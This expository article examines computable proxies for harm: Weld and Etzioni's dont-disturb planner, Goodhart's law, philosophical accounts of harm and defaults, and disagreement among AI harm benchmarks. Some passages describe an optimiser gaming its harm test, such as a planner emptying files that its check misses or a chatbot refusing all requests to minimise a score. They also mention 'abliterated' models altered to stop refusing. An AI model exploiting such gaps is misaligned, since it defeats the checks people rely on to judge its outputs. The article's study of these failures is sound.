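# Measurable proxies for concepts such as harm, and why they fail when optimised

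## What a proxy predicate is and why people use one

A proxy predicate is a test that a computer can run and that stands in for a concept nobody can measure directly, such as harm. Designers of AI systems use these tests to screen outputs, choose between plans and train models. The test may be a list of forbidden outcomes, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a judge model, which is a language model that receives an output and returns a verdict such as "harmful". Many of these tests agree with human judgement in nearly every case their designers check, but fail once a system searches hard for outcomes that score well.

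### A planner with a harm test

An early case comes from classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent whose user orders it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (documents in a typesetting format common in science) without backing them up. Nothing in the order forbids this. Weld and Etzioni wanted a planner that would avoid harming people while following their orders, so they had to define harm in a form a planner could compute.

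Their main device is a constraint called dont-disturb. The designer writes a logical condition C, and the planner may not take any action that makes C false where it was true at the start. Formally, let W₀ describe the world before the plan begins and Wⱼ the world after step j. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every assignment of objects to the variables in C, C holds in Wⱼ whenever it held in W₀. For the disk, C is the condition that each item is either on tape or still exists as a file.

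Suppose the planner is about to add an action that deletes paper.tex. It checks the action's effect against the condition and finds a conflict if paper.tex is not on tape. It can archive the file first or look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, the planner must refuse the order, because a dont-disturb constraint outranks the user's goal.

This condition is quite a good stand-in for "do not destroy the user's work", but it is easy to find cases where it fails. If the planner has an action that empties a file and keeps its name, it can apply that action to paper.tex to free the space. This wipes out the paper, but the condition stays true because a file called paper.tex is still on the disk. Conversely, deleting a temporary file that nobody will ever open violates the condition if the file is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni do not discuss these two cases, though both follow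 from the condition as they wrote it. They had doubts about whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm, and their planner also needs complete information about a world that changes only through its own actions.

### The terms

A predicate is something that is true or false of a case, such as "is on tape" for files. The *target concept* is the concept people care about, here harm, and people use judgement to decide where it applies. *Intuitive judgement* means the verdict that informed people give on a described case after thinking about it. The *proxy predicate*, or *proxy*, is the computable test that replaces the target concept.

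H(x) is 1 if informed people judge case x harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is 1 if the proxy flags x and 0 otherwise. The proxy can err in two ways. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the proxy flags (P = 1, H = 0). A *missed harm*, which statisticians call a false negative, is a harmful case that the proxy passes (P = 0, H = 1). The disk planner provides an example of each of the four combinations of H and P.

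| Action | Proxy | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a paper | flags | harmful | agreement |
| Delete a paper that is also on tape | passes | harmless | agreement |
| Delete a useless temporary file not on tape | flags | harmless | false positive |
| Empty the only copy of a paper, keeping its name | passes | harmful | missed harm |

Many proxies give a score s(x) instead of a yes or no, and the designer picks a threshold t and flags every case that scores t or higher. Lowering t catches more harm but also flags more harmless cases. Unless every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one, any choice of t will miss some harm or flag some harmless cases.

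*Ordinary cases* are the cases on which people built and checked the proxy. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for outcomes that score well on the proxy. One measure is the number of candidates from which the process picks the best. *Proxy failure* occurs when optimising the proxy further makes outcomes worse as judged by the target concept. The philosopher Neth uses the term in this sense in *Against Proxy Optimization* and asks under what conditions proxy failure happens.

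### Why designers settle for a proxy

The most obvious reason to use a proxy is that it takes less computation. Weld and Etzioni considered alternatives before choosing constraints. A utility function, which gives every state of the world a value, would let the planner weigh harm against benefit. But the planner would then have to find the best plan rather than an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every possible plan. Demanding a proof in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless is also computationally intractable. The dont-disturb check takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the condition. With five effects and a two-part condition, that is about ten comparisons. The planner runs the check every time it adds an action, so a human reviewer could not replace it.

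A written test is also consistent, in that it returns the same verdict for the same input. People disagree about harm, and the same person may judge the same case differently on another day. Rules about harm can still contradict one another, and for standard constraints on behaviour no algorithm can always detect this. Weld and Etzioni avoided the problem by using dont-disturb constraints, which forbid only new violations. These constraints never conflict, because a planner that does nothing satisfies them all. But this solution also changed what counts as harm. The planner need not protect a private file that everyone can already read when the plan begins, and harm caused by inaction does not count. Asimov's First Law, from which Weld and Etzioni took their title, explicitly covers inaction.

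Even with unlimited computing time, the designer would have to write down a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a "regulator", meaning whoever steers the system, with a true goal G(s) for each state s. The regulator does not know G well enough to act on it, so it acts on a measure M(s) instead. Neth describes the same problem in decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function but leaves open which one. Any utility function that someone can write out omits some things of value.

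A proxy can still be the better choice, and Neth gives a rule for when. Let c be the value given up to find and use the true measure, and let ℓ be the value lost by maximising the proxy instead. The true measure is worth using only if c is no greater than ℓ. For a harm test that screens a few routine actions, ℓ may be tiny and c enormous. But ℓ depends on how hard the system optimises, so a proxy that was worth using under weak search can lose too much value under strong search, even if the test itself hasn't changed.

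### Three ways to differ from the target

Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy by how they depart from what they stand for.

A *subset proxy* depends on only some of the features that determine the target. For example, a harm test might count physical injury and financial loss but not humiliation or fear. It would then give the same score to two plans that differ only in how much they frighten people. Neth concentrates on this kind of proxy because limits on measurement so easily produce it.

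A *simplified proxy* uses the right features but combines them too simply. Let x be the amount of injury a plan causes and y the amount of financial loss, and suppose that on reflection people would count injury ten times as heavily as loss, so that harm is 10x + y. A designer who does not know the weights uses x + y. Plan A causes one unit of injury and five of loss, while plan B causes no injury and eight units of loss. The proxy gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 8, so A looks less harmful. The target gives A a score of 15 and B a score of 8, so the proxy ranks the plans in the wrong order even though it measures both features correctly.

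A *correlated proxy* measures something other than the target that people expect to rise and fall with it. For example, a company might count complaints about its chatbot to measure the harm the chatbot does. Some harmed users never complain, but in ordinary use more complaints probably go with more harm.

The distinction affects how a proxy can be improved. Measuring more features can improve a subset proxy, provided the missing features are measurable, and better weights can improve a simplified one. Neither change improves the complaint count, which tracks harm only while whatever links the two remains in place. Real tests often mix the kinds. For example, a filter that looks for violent words ignores most of what makes a text harmful, and the words are only a sign of the rest.

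### Proxy as target and proxy as limit

A system can use a harm score in two ways. With the *proxy as target*, the system picks the option with the lowest harm score. With the *proxy as limit*, the system maximises something else, g(x), among the options whose harm score stays below the threshold t. The dont-disturb constraint is a limit. Weld and Etzioni also considered a different kind of harm, wasting resources, and suggested a constraint that the agent use as little as possible. That makes resource use a target, and they noted that the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

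A proxy used as a target rewards every reduction in the score, whatever the reason. A chatbot trained only to minimise a harm score can do very well by refusing all requests. If an odd writing style also lowers the score, the chatbot benefits from adopting it, even when its answer was already harmless. Scoring errors anywhere on the scale can therefore affect how the chatbot behaves.

When the proxy is used as a limit, a planner gains nothing by going further below the threshold. The most important errors are harms that the proxy misses and that also help achieve the goal. Emptying paper.tex is one of these, because it frees disk space. Weld and Etzioni's planner is a mild case, since it accepts any plan that meets the goal and the constraints and does not look for the plan that frees the most space. But the limit can still steer the search towards harms the proxy misses. Suppose the tape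 drive is broken and the files on the disk exist nowhere else. Every deletion now violates the condition, so the planner rejects each one, and emptying files may be the only plan left. A planner that maximised free space would empty the papers whenever that freed the most space, even if the tape drive worked.

When a proxy is used as a limit, false positives rule out harmless plans. Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may then search much deeper for a safe solution or never halt. A limit is often safer against weak search, and designers sometimes treat it as the safer arrangement. But Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model admits only states whose measured value reaches a threshold, and they find that this alone creates enough selection pressure for two of their four mechanisms.

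### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the problem began as a joke about monetary policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled his time as an economist at the Bank of England, where a 1970 study had found a fairly stable relationship linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. The finding suggested that interest rates would be enough to keep money growth steady, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit, which it did in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship implied. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart thought the change of regime explained much of the growth, because it had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relationship broke down worst for whichever definition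 of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

He turned this observation into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. In the usual wording, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from evaluating public programmes, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with noticing the problem first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved.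 A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, because each confession raised the clearance rate.

The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). AI researchers have adapted it again. In *Goodhart's Law*, Bloom and Nesov write that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. This wording no longer requires people who react to the measure, as the banks and the burglar did, because a search program can produce the same result without knowing why anybody chose the test.

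Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, sort the ways this can happen into four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in that score.
- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.
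- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, exploits the regulator's choice of proxy.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping on the grounds that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which is a weaker condition than proxy failure. An option chosen for its high score may be less good than the score suggested and still be better than the alternatives.

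## Why harm resists an exact definition

Weld and Etzioni's planner compared the world after each step with the world at the start, so it counted only new damage as harm. Most philosophers who try to define harm instead compare how well the person fares with how well they would have fared if the event had never happened.

### The counterfactual comparative account

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than they are as a result of the event. The closest such world is the one most like the actual world.

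The word "overall" allows for mixed effects. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme gives the example of a student who would have fallen ill without a vaccine. The injection harms her in one respect, because it hurts her arm, but benefits her overall. The account also explains how a painless death can be a harm, since the person loses any good years that would have followed.

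The philosopher Ben Bradley describes two cases in which the account seems to give the wrong answer. In one, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. In the other case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died at almost the same moment anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. If Bradley is right about both cases, a harm test built on the account would wrongly count keeping the golf clubs as a harm and would miss the harm done by the heart attack.

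Philosophers call it *pre-emption* when one cause does its damage before a second can do the same, as in the heart attack case. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a more realistic example, in which a military drone bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. It seems clear that the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

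Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. The counterfactual account, on which to harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, faces counterexamples. So does its main rival, on which to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that probably neither account is true.

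### Attempts to save the account

Hanna defends the account in the golf clubs case by accepting that Batman harms Robin, though only a little. He argues that the Joker surely harms Robin by depriving him of a present. Since the Joker's scheme affects Robin only through Batman's change of mind, that change of mind must harm Robin too if the Joker's action does. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. He also denies that the account makes every failure to give a present a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, Batman may never have considered the gift, in which case Robin would be no better off.

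Other defenders reach different verdicts on such cases, so people can evidently agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a particular act was harmful. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, discusses a man who buys a friend a hat and then keeps it. As Hanna reports the argument, the man's intention was probably so unstable that he would have kept the hat even in the closest possible world where he did not change his mind, so he did his friend no harm. Neil Feit, who defends and extends the account as a whole in *Bad things* (2023), argues in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) that the disputed cases are cases of harming.

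In the heart attack case, Klocksiem and Hanna distinguish overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, meaning harm in some respect. Invasive surgery that saves a patient's life is pro tanto harmful but overall beneficial. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it hurts and kills Batman, but it need not be overall harmful, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Hanna adds, drawing on Feit's work on plural harm, that several events can be harmful together even when no single one makes a difference. The heart attack and the cannonball are an example, since Batman would have lived if neither had happened.

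This is fairly convincing for the heart attack but much less so when the same person supplies both causes. In a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight chokes Phil in a rage, but would have dismembered him if he had not learned some anger management. The account implies that the choking benefits Phil overall. Bradley objects that an attacker could then turn his assaults into benefits by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something far worse.

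Hanna changes the definition to deal with this. Under the new definition, a free act harms someone overall if they would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act *of that type*. The agent's more fundamental intentions determine the type. Knight's basic intention was to hurt Phil, and restraining himself was secondary, so Hanna compares the choking with a world where Knight does not try to hurt Phil at all. If Knight could not control himself, Hanna keeps the original comparison and accepts that the choking was a benefit.

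Thieme repairs the account by considering the available options rather than intentions. Suppose Arya, who has a painful disease, must take one of three drugs. The red drug A would cure her, the blue drug B would leave her with a life not worth living, and the blue drug C would leave her even worse off. She takes B, but would otherwise have taken C. On the original account, B therefore benefits her, which seems absurd when a cure was available. Thieme first separates outcomes close enough to the best to be worth wanting from those that are not. Only A is close enough, so the relevant comparison is between taking the red drug and taking a blue one. Taking a blue drug is worse for Arya, and taking B is a way of taking a blue drug, so B harms her. The method works less well in the Knight case. Thieme counts an outcome as close enough to the best if it is more like the best available outcome than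 the worst. A choking that Phil survives is probably more like being left alone than like being dismembered, and if so, it still counts as a benefit.

Each repair corrects some of the verdicts but would be harder to use as a test. A program that applied Hanna's version would have to determine which of an agent's intentions was more fundamental, and Thieme concedes that "close enough to the best" is vague. The dispute also continues. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the account only appears neutral about what well-being consists in, and *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) raises another objection based on the same kinds of case.

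### Trouble in the standard cases

Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that the account fails in most standard cases, not only for cannonballs and rage-filled attackers. A designer might have accepted errors limited to those examples. In most standard cases, he holds, there is no fact about how the victim's life would have gone without the harm. It is therefore neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not have been, so the condition in the definition is not met.

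Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, had already described one way such a gap can arise. Suppose S dies at twenty, and the value of S's life up to then is X. If the laws of physics leave some things to chance, many worlds in which S survives are equally close to the actual one. In three of them, S's life has a total value of X + 2, X + 4 or X + 6. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages S's brain and causes lifelong agony, for a total of X − 10. Depending on which of these worlds we compare it with, the death ranges from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10, so it is not determinately true that dying at twenty harmed S. Pitcovski and Peet consider replies that set the freak worlds aside, but argue that these go wrong whenever the actual world is itself a freak one. Such a reply can imply that an event was a benefit and that its absence would also have been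 a benefit.

A harm test can avoid most of this difficulty by using probabilities. If the three ordinary futures are equally likely and the probability of the fourth is close to zero, S's expected loss from the death is about 4 units. This doesn't settle whether "S would have been better off" is true, but it gives a program a number to work with. That number is only as accurate as the probabilities, which have to come from a model of what would have happened.

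### Expected harm and the default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula of this kind. They start from a causal model, which is a set of equations showing how each variable depends on others and on chance. An agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The modeller also chooses a *default action* ā, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. The harm done is

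h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where U is the affected person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The term P(y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The maximum with zero keeps cases where the person came out ahead from cancelling cases where they lost.

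Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. An algorithm that compared only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

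Richens and colleagues then subtract a harm penalty from the utility, giving V = U − λh, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent prefers treatment 1, as they say doctors do.

The figure of 0.1 can't be calculated from survival statistics alone, because it depends on which patients treatment 2 kills. Its harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have recovered without it. A trial would record the same 20 per cent mortality in both cases. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the treatment's effect is independent of how the patient would have fared untreated.

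The result also depends on the default. The table below extends the example by making treatment 1 the default, as a hospital might if that treatment were the standard of care. It keeps the assumption of independence.

| Action | Survival | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

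Whether a failure to help counts as harm depends on what the modeller treats as normal, as in the golf-club problem. A doctor who withholds treatment does no harm if the default is not to treat, but more harm than anyone else if the default is to treat.

Beckers and colleagues point out that using a default *action* can cause a formula to miss a harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the doctor's action with itself and returns zero.

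### A definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that need not result from any particular action. They also replace the simple test of what would have happened with a more elaborate definition of causation. Let X = x be what happened and X = x′ an alternative. Then x rather than x′ causes an outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

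- **AC1.** Both X = x and the outcome o actually occurred.
- **AC2.** If one switches X to x′ while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, o′ occurs, and o′ is incompatible with o. The set may be empty.
- **AC3.** X contains no superfluous parts.

The second condition solves the heart-attack case. The model includes a variable for whether the cannonball kills Batman, and its actual value is "no", because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack and hold that variable at "no", Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, even though he would have died without it.

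The definition of harm adds a utility u for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a default utility d. The event X = x harms a person if conditions H1 and H2 hold, and *strictly* harms them if H3 holds as well:

- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- **H2.** There is an alternative x′ such that x rather than x′ causes o rather than some better outcome o′.
- **H3.** Simply switching to x′, with nothing held fixed, would not have led to an outcome worse than o.

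Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping his golf clubs if Robin had no reason to expect them. The default is then that Robin goes without the clubs, and he is no worse off than that. Under H2, a surgeon does not harm a patient by operating when surgery can offer only temporary relief. The patient ends up worse off than the default of being alive and healthy, but the surgery did not cause that outcome in place of a better one.

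Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to an autonomous car. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence instead. This injures Bob, but much less severely than the collision would have. Let O = 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle, and let each outcome's utility equal its value of O. Suppose the manufacturer has given the car two options here, to do nothing or to steer into the fence.

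If the default is that Bob is unhurt (d = 1), H1 holds because the actual outcome, 0.5, is less than 1. For H2, we change the car's action to "do nothing" but hold fixed the fact that it does not hit the other vehicle. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused an injury rather than no injury, and H2 holds too. For H3, we hold nothing fixed. If the car does nothing, it hits the other vehicle and the outcome is 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

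The calculation for H2 oddly relies on a situation in which the car neither swerves nor hits the vehicle straight ahead of it. The same device gave the right answer for the heart attack. Here the result is harm, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg hold that there is no harm in a case with essentially the same structure.

Bob does not accept the manufacturer's account either, claiming that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. This adds a third option to the model, with an outcome of 1. If he is right about his driving, H3 holds for this alternative and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try a lower default for Bob, but its effect is easy to work out.

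| Options in the model | Default utility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, hit the fence | 1 | harm, but not strict harm |
| Do nothing, hit the fence, alert Bob | 1 | strict harm, if Bob is right |
| Either set | 0.5 or lower | no harm |

### Choosing the default

Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options belong in the model. In other cases, people disagree only about the default. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who decides not to tip his waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the natural default is that the waiter receives a tip, so the diner harms him by not leaving one. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner does no harm. Yet the causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both places, and the same as in the golf clubs example.

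A hospital's dispute with a family takes the same form. An AI system is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is the best policy overall. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life may also be using different defaults.

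Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, and they have a good case when the aim is to analyse disagreements, because Bob and the manufacturer can see exactly where they differ. But Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default and accept that reasonable people will choose differently. Someone who wants a program to detect harm needs to choose a default in advance.

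Philosophers have looked for a baseline that would suit every case. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, proposes inaction, so that an act is harmful if the person fares worse than they would have if the agent had left them alone. This handles Knight's attack on Phil well, since Phil would have been unhurt if Knight had done nothing to him. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that the proposal fails when an agent performs several actions at once. Norcross instead lets the context of a conversation select the relevant alternative, so the same act may count as harm in one discussion and not in another. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. No baseline has won general agreement, so whichever one a designer picks will be disputed.

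### Is a complete specification impossible?

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that no specification of harm could ever be complete. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about the classification before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O) for any specification whose ground truth is external to it, so such a specification always leaves some uncertainty.

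In the proof sketch, O is external to the specification, so O contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would have to determine O fully, so no specification is complete.

The argument depends on what "external" means. If it means that the specification lacks some of the information in O, the theorem is true by definition, and Young would still have to show that harm is external in this sense. If it means only that something other than the specification determines which cases are harmful, the first step does not follow. For example, suppose a panel's verdicts determine which of four cases are harmful, and it finds that two are. A clerk copies the verdicts into a table. H(O) is 1 bit, and the table supplies the whole bit, although the panel's judgement is entirely external to the table. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything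 about its territory. But a map leaves things out because of its size and purpose, and it can record some feature completely even though it is separate from the territory.

Young's supporting argument has the same gap. It starts with *semantic entropy*, a measure of how many meanings people attach to a word. If half of people took "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, its semantic entropy would be 1.5 bits. Young reasons that whenever semantic entropy is above zero, H(O) is too, and that the specification must therefore fail to capture all of O. But a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a written record of the toss captures all of it. A word can also be ambiguous without making every case uncertain. For example, an assault that injures, terrifies and bankrupts its victim is harmful in all three senses.

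Young proposes an empirical test of whether I(O;I) ≤ H(O), but this inequality holds for any two random variables, so no data could refute it. He also measures H(O) by how much people disagree, although he defines O as a function that gives each case one answer. He offers the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of how safe a system is, but a specification that labelled every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would score a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would recover the truth.

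If informed people disagree about some cases even after thinking about them, a test given only a description of each case cannot predict every person's verdict, because the description does not fully determine how each person will judge the case. Suppose every case split people 80 to 20, with the majority saying "harmful" in half of the cases. A single person's verdict would have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the case would still leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so a test could provide at most 0.28 bits of information about that verdict. It could still match the majority every time. The limit applies to predicting individual verdicts and does not settle whether a test could meet a standard that people had agreed on.

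An exact definition of harm might also be too long to write down. Twenty yes-or-no features describe 1,048,576 cases, and an arbitrary classification of them takes one bit for each. Harm is not arbitrary, so a much shorter specification might do, but nobody has shown how short it could be or produced one that informed people accept in every case. That is enough to support Young's practical advice to build systems that can operate safely with an incomplete specification, though he acknowledges that others could challenge his assumptions.

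### One default for every case

The definition from Beckers and colleagues is probably the most careful of those above. It agrees with common judgement about the heart attack, the golf clubs and the allergic patient when someone chooses the default for each case. A program that applied the definition automatically would need a rule for choosing the default, and the simplest rule is to use a fixed number.

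Suppose Robin's utility is 0.6, and Batman keeps golf clubs that would have raised it to 0.65. In a second case, a burglar robs Robin, and his utility falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Most people would say that the burglar harmed Robin and Batman did not. Yet Robin ends up at 0.6 in both cases, and in both a different choice would have left him better off. The program flags both cases if the default utility d is above 0.6 and neither if it is 0.6 or lower, so no fixed default gets both right. A planner that treated the low default as a limit could also take from Robin whatever he had above it.

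Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with context. This would distinguish the two cases, because Robin was entitled to keep his possessions but had no claim to the clubs. The program would then have to determine what each person is entitled to expect. A designer could write rules for that or use a judge model, but either would be another proxy.

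## How harm is measured in AI systems, and how far the measures agree

Companies that build AI systems have to measure harm even though there is no agreed definition of it. They usually send a set of requests to a model and score the answers with a test, which serves as the working definition. The results influence which models they train further, release or buy. If such tests give different results from each other or from human judgement on ordinary cases, they are unreliable even before any system starts searching for outcomes that score well.

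### From concept to score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that divides measurement into four levels. They illustrate it with text that demeans social groups.

- The *background concept* is everything people might mean by "demeaning".
- The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. A researcher might pick three groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and look for patterns such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease.
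- The *instrument* is the procedure for finding those patterns, for example written guidelines for human annotators or a trained classifier.
- The *measurement* is the resulting number, such as three demeaning comparisons in one answer.

The background concept corresponds to the target concept, and the instrument to the proxy. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to, and it can fail at more than one level. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is wrong, and more careful counting will not help. The instrument can also fail, for example when annotators overlook comparisons that are on the list. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a test, which makes it hard to tell these errors apart.

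### From usage policy to test

The definition of harm often comes from an AI company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. Researchers turn the policy into harm categories and write prompts for each one. A judge model then marks the tested model's answers using a *rubric*, a set of marking instructions.

The category definitions tend to be short. Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, defines its violent crime category as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crime. Some definitions divide a category into levels. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a Singapore government agency's scheme that puts suicidal thoughts at level 1 of self-harm and ongoing or imminent self-harm at level 2.

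In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 published taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks and found 144 harm categories defined clearly enough to classify. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a user who reveals that another person is hurting them. One of their examples is a child who asks for homework help and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A chatbot that ignores the remark and helps with the homework says nothing that an output category forbids. These lists are therefore subset proxies, which leave out part of what people care about. Egal and Taskin also sent five messages of this kind to six chatbots. None of the 30 replies asked the open follow-up question that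 guidance on interviewing children recommends.

Tests can also differ greatly even when they start from similar policies. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five harm benchmarks whose categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark consists of a prompt set and a *scorer*, which includes the judge model, the rubric and the scale.

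| Benchmark | Judge model | What counts towards an unsafe verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | The answer raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | The answer scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for complying against policy |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | The answer contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | The answer does not refuse, and is specific and convincing |
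| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | The model gives some level of answer |

Suppose a model explains in general terms how criminals use data breaches to find private information, but gives no steps to follow. This is unsafe under the ForbiddenQuestions rubric because the model answered, but probably safe under the JailbreakBench rubric because the answer lacks specific details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found many of this kind.

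### Five prompt sets under five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open-source models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop them refusing), and six popular models with further training, some of it for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

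The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97 per cent of the answers to its own prompts unsafe. For the same answers, the figure was about 45 per cent with the StrongREJECT scorer, 35 with HarmEval, 29 with HEx-PHI and 12 with JailbreakBench, an almost fourfold difference among these four. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave similarly high rates on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models.

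Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the effects of changing the scorer and changing the prompts. The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers when the prompts were fixed, and 0.099 across prompt sets when the scorer was fixed. Changing the scorer made more difference for 8 of the 13 models. They call this result suggestive because the sample is small (p = 0.05). They also cannot tell whether the judge model, the rubric or the scale matters most, since all three changed together.

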